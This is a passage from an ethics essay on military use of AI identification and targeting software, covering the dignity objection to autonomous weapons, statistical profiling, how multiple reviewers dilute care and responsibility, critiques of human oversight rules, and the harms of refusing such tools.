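Opponents of autonomous weapons often argue that machines can't tell civilians from fighters. Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that, on this reasoning, the weapons become acceptable once machines can make this distinction. The argument from dignity is meant to hold even then. According to this argument, soldiers may kill a person only if they respond to him as an individual. A statistical profile records how people like him tend to behave, so killing him because he fits it wrongs him even if he is a fighter.

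*Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2018) sets out several versions of the dignity objection. The lawyer Christof Heyns argues that the target becomes "an object that has to be destroyed", with no chance to appeal to anyone's humanity. He adds that the people in whose name the machine kills also lose something, because they no longer make the moral decision themselves. Heyns was writing about autonomous weapons, so his argument applies less directly to software whose proposals an officer approves, but it applies almost fully if the officer checks only the target's sex.

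A difficulty for the dignity objection is that people rely on signs too. A gun crew that shells a trench knows nothing about the men in it except where they are. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, observe that critics have struggled to explain why it matters morally whether a machine or a person kills a combatant. Sharkey accepts that other weapons also compromise dignity and advises opponents of autonomous weapons not to rest their case on dignity alone. *Robots and respect*, an essay on the same weapons, finds the foundations of the objection weaker than critics have claimed, yet strong enough to support a ban.

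A narrower version of the objection survives this reply better. According to *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022), the legal scholar Eidelson argues that relying too heavily on statistics can fail to treat people as individuals when available evidence would give a more accurate picture of them, though the duty to treat them as individuals has limits. On this view, a profile is a reason to look more closely at the man, and the wrong is failing to do so. An officer who reads the electrician's file and finds out why he phones members of the group has treated him as an individual, even though software proposed his name.

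Soldiers know that a uniform identifies them to the enemy, and civilians can stay safer by not wearing one. But nobody can avoid looking like a militant to software that searches phone records if the signs it looks for are secret and include things like changing phones. Publishing the signs would help militants evade them, so an army that uses such software has to accept that it is judging people by rules they can't follow.

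The officer also needs evidence that she can judge for herself. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that human judgement becomes empty when AI agents have already combined and interpreted the intelligence, and that anyone overseeing those agents would need another AI tool that does its own interpreting. The argument is overstated for a single disputed item, because a reviewer can still play the original phone call. It is more convincing for a summary of 10,000 calls, because no reviewer could listen to them all before the decision.

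### When each reviewer counts on the others

Adding reviewers can make each one less careful. In the bystander effect, people are less likely to act because a group shares the task. Programmers at Meta often ask a whole team to review a change to the company's software. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) reports that changes spent 11.6% less time in review when a system instead picked one of three suitable reviewers at random. Reviewers spent about as long on each change as before, so they seem to have started sooner. The experiment doesn't show whether they found more errors.

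If two reviewers judged independently, they would have to become much more careless to cancel out the benefit of a second check. Compared with a single reviewer who wrongly accepts 21% of false matches, they would do worse only if each accepted more than 46%. But if their verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, that threshold falls to 32%, and reviewers who trust each other to catch mistakes could plausibly reach it. A commander can test whether they do by inserting the same kinds of false match when reviewers think they are working alone and when they know that others will check after them.

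If three people knowingly approve an unjust detention, each is fully to blame for it. But someone can honestly approve one step without taking a view on the whole process. The second reviewer at the shared desk, who doesn't know what the traveller is accused of or what will happen to him, can't take responsibility for the detention. Before she accepts the job, she should at least know what the army does with her answers.

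Somebody else therefore has to answer for the decision as a whole. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), which discusses academic peer review among other cases, argues that a record of who contributed can't show whether a reviewer understood the judgement and could defend it. At the checkpoint, the lieutenant is the natural person to answer for the decision. Even if the match, the file and the man's status are all correct, the lieutenant should be able to explain why the army needs to hold this man, in words he would be willing to use in front of the man's family.

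### Whether checking makes a bad system acceptable

Green mainly criticizes rules that require human oversight. Of the 41 policy documents on government algorithms he examined, 20 restrict decisions made by software alone, 14 stress human discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that most research shows people can't reliably do what these documents expect. For instance, London police using live face recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

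If he is correct, the rules do harm, because they reassure the public and let agencies adopt software they would otherwise have to defend. When something goes wrong, the person using the software gets the blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the software companies and later the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief and the companies had put the system into use.

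The claim about what people can do is too pessimistic for some tasks. Even untrained volunteers rejected most of the hardest false matches, which is much better than no check. Green himself expects some improvement from better design, such as having people decide before they see the software's answer. He wants agencies to prove that human oversight works before they rely on it, not to abolish it.

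Later researchers have tried to say what such proof would involve. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe, and includes people who monitor the system's performance over time as well as those who check individual results. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A soldier who can see the evidence but can't stop the detention lacks causal power. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for oversight by reviewers who can't exercise independent judgement in practice, and recommends testing whether reviewers have enough time, evidence, expertise, authority and protection.

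This work answers only half of Green's argument. He also says that perfect oversight would make unjust systems harder to oppose. Suppose reviewers removed every civilian from a list like the one reported for Lavender. The army could still use the list to kill thousands of minor militants, and anyone who questioned the killings would be told that three officers had checked each name. Wired's *In Ukraine, Identifying the Dead Comes at a Human Rights Cost* (2023) makes a similar argument about humanitarian work. Fedorov told an interviewer that most of Ukraine's uses of Clearview would not be public, and then mentioned identifying dead and captured soldiers. According to Wired, people's respect for care of the dead made the other uses look better.

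Green would require an agency to justify in writing that the software suits the decision at all, and then get public approval. He designed this for courts, police and welfare offices. In a war, the people being filmed often can't vote for the government filming them, and the army will want to keep its reasons secret. A parliamentary committee could still hear the army's case in private, along with aid groups or lawyers who know the area. The army would then not be approving its own system, although the people being searched still wouldn't have consented to it.

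### What people lose if nobody uses it

Refusing to use the software also harms people. Families wait years for a body, children stay in institutions, and people who shot prisoners go unpunished. Wired accepts the duty to identify the dead, but argues that face recognition is too dangerous to the living to use for this purpose, even if it worked. The argument is strongest where DNA can identify the body. Relatives can agree to give a sample for one stated purpose, and Ukraine has matched most of its bodies this way. The argument is weaker for an enemy soldier whose family has never given a sample, because a face search may be the only way to find the family. Even DNA from willing relatives needs protection, since whoever captured the register could use it to trace soldiers' families.

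Unaided people also make mistakes. Passport officers accepted photographs of the wrong person, and American observers in Kabul mistook an aid worker for a bomber without software identifying him as one. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* repeats the roboticist Ronald Arkin's point that human combatants are unreliable and commit war crimes alarmingly often. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, reject the conclusion that dispassionate machines would therefore kill more ethically, citing the history of systematic killing. Their objection is much weaker against software that helps soldiers decide whom to let through.

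Without the device, the soldiers at the contested town might question every young man. If a fifth of the 100,000 travellers are young men, that means 20,000 stops instead of 145. The device spares nearly all of these men from questioning, but it photographs every traveller. An army that deleted the pictures of people who didn't match would keep most of the benefit without building an archive. Travellers couldn't tell whether the pictures had been deleted, so someone outside the army would have to inspect the devices.
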